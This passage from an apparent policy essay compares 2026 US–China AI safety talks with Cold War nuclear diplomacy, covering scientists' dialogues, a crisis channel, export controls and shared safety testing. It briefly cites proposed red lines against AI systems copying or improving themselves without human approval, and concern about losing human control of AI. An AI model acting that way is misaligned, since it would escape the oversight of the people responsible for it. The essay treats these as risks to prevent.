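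The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest equivalent in AI to the Pugwash conferences. They have brought together leading computer scientists from China and the West, first in Britain in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work behind today's AI, and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. It cited the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together across the divide to avoid nuclear catastrophe. In Venice, it called for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

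Some of this resembles what governments later wrote. The 2026 incident channel looks like a small part of the emergency planning proposed at Venice, and the Chinese phrase about human control would fit in any of the scientists' statements. But China's science ministry had already written in its 2021 ethical norms that AI must always stay under human control, two years before the first of these meetings. The Lima sentence also had an official precedent in the 2022 formula, and the White House wanted a channel in 2026 because it was alarmed by a particular model.

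The dialogues may still have influenced what Chinese officials knew. Yao and several other Chinese participants have standing with their government, much as the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did. In May 2024 Chinese diplomats called the danger of losing control of AI academic, but by September 2026 their government was putting human control into a summit statement. The scientists could have contributed to this change, but so could Mythos, and no public document distinguishes their effects. None of the two governments' joint official texts includes the red lines.

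### The AI talks beside the nuclear ones

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI, do not change the balance of power, and have no enforcement or verification. She would judge them as confidence-building measures. The talks use the easier techniques from nuclear practice but almost none of the demanding ones.

| Technique | Nuclear example | US–China AI talks, December 2026 |
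|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | Hotline of 1963 | Agreed in September; no published rules or staff |
| Quiet preparation | Kissinger and Dobrynin | Contacts before the Beijing summit |
| Standing delegation | Geneva test-ban conference of 1958–1962, 353 meetings | None; one confirmed session in 2026 |
| Separation from other disputes | Incidents at Sea meetings | Little; the talks share officials and a calendar with trade |
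| Agreed definitions | Counting rules of SALT II | None published |
| Private forum for accusations | Standing Consultative Commission | None |
| Inspection | INF Treaty | None |

The AI talks differ most from nuclear practice in that they are held within the trade negotiations. This has some advantages, since the trade officials meet often, both presidents follow their work, and He Lifeng and Bessent can reach their leaders quickly. Kissinger and Dobrynin also bargained over many subjects at once, but they had delegations in session that could turn an outline into a text, and nobody is known to be doing that work on AI.

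The arrangement also makes it easy to link AI to other issues. At Geneva the Chinese had to change the subject to raise export controls, but chips are already on He and Bessent's agenda. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it lapses, the AI dialogue could end too, even if neither side has a complaint about AI. By contrast, the Incidents at Sea meetings lasted partly because naval officers ran them on their own schedule.

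The two governments also have no private channel for accusations. The White House published its charge about distilled models in a memo, and Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks during his television interview on the Shenzhen understanding. In the 1970s, the Soviets were able to change course without admitting anything because the Standing Consultative Commission met in private. With the distillation charge public, a Chinese company that quietly stopped distilling American models in 2026 would seem to be admitting that it had done so.

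Finally, nothing binds the next government. The AI talks have already lapsed once, when the US president changed, and in 2024 there was no treaty, office or annual meeting that an incoming president would have had to end.

### Why Beijing suspects a trap

Sullivan says that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to restrict a capability "as being a trap". They have some reason to, because the United States leads in AI and already restricts China's access to chips. A shared limit could look like another way to keep China behind. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan in much the same way in 1946.

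Sullivan also offers a more charitable explanation for the Chinese response at Geneva. He thinks Chinese leaders were more interested in using AI across the economy than in racing to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. In his view, they saw losing control of such a machine as a remote problem that the Americans were creating for themselves. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says China sees "multiple races" instead of a single one. If China holds that view, it can reasonably ask why it should accept restraints when American companies are the ones creating the danger.

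Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested. He thinks it trails because it lacks computing power, and says some Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". His account fits the timing better, since Beijing announced the new dialogue within weeks of Mythos. The two explanations call for different tactics. If Chinese officials had simply not taken the risk seriously, a demonstration could change their minds, as Mythos perhaps did. If they took it seriously all along but feared being kept permanently behind, better evidence of danger will not help much, and Washington would have to offer terms that leave China room to catch up.

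Americans are suspicious of China too. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing gets easier terms by pleading that it is behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks as cases that Washington came to regret. Aalok Mehta, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed that the winner of the race would take everything.

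### What the talks should cover

Almost nobody close to the talks is proposing a treaty. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and that Trump felt free to approve discussions because he was confident of the American lead. If Chan is right, American willingness may shrink as China catches up, while Chinese fear of being locked into an inferior position should fade. Both governments would then be ready for a serious bargain at the same time only if the American lead were large enough to reassure Washington and small enough to reassure Beijing.

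The Carnegie Endowment (2026) backed the administration's decision to put AI on the Beijing agenda but accepted that the Geneva talks had achieved little. It expected Chinese models to match Mythos soon, and a dangerous model can do harm anywhere, regardless of where it was made. This argument does not depend on trusting China, because Washington would want to know about an accident with a Chinese model however bad relations were.

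Several specialists would start with communication. Lonergan draws on the Cold War's confidence-building measures, though she expects both the rivalry and the technology to raise new difficulties. For example, China sees AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security, so its officials may want to discuss "misuse" that Americans would call free speech. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to be talking regularly before a crisis forces them to use the crisis line. The unanswered calls on the military lines support their argument, and routine contact would at least let each side learn who on the other side is able to answer. However, regular contact would not prevent a deliberate refusal to talk, and Beijing has used such refusals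 as a penalty for thirty years.

A more ambitious proposal is for the two countries to compare their safety testing, which Bessent said he expected. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that a Brookings panel had also looked for practical uses of the dialogue that October. Both countries have people who do safety testing, and a shared test method would be useful even without an agreed limit. If governments later wanted to require that training stop at some level of hacking ability, they would need a common test to define that level.

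Good tests are difficult to share because they contain sensitive information. To measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard, and a list of those steps would help a weapons programme. American officials would also show a rival what their best models can do. The two sides could begin by sharing how they run tests but not the questions. They would still have to agree on what the tests are for, because Chinese rules on releasing AI to the public largely concern political content.

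The hardest choice for Washington is whether to ease export controls on chips in return for Chinese promises about AI safety. China brought up the controls at Geneva, so easing them is probably the best inducement Washington has. But an American president would be trading chips that can be counted for a promise that nobody can yet check, and could not take the chips back if China broke it. Smaller offers may have little effect. Washington already licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because China wants to build its own. In November he ruled out any connection between chips and safety, saying that keeping humans in charge of military action had "nothing to do with competition", and the US government tightened the controls again that week.

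Sceptics can accept a dialogue on these terms as long as Washington signs nothing. Trachtenberg gives the same advice on nuclear weapons. Trump seems to agree with the sceptics for now. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he allowed that "we have to watch it".
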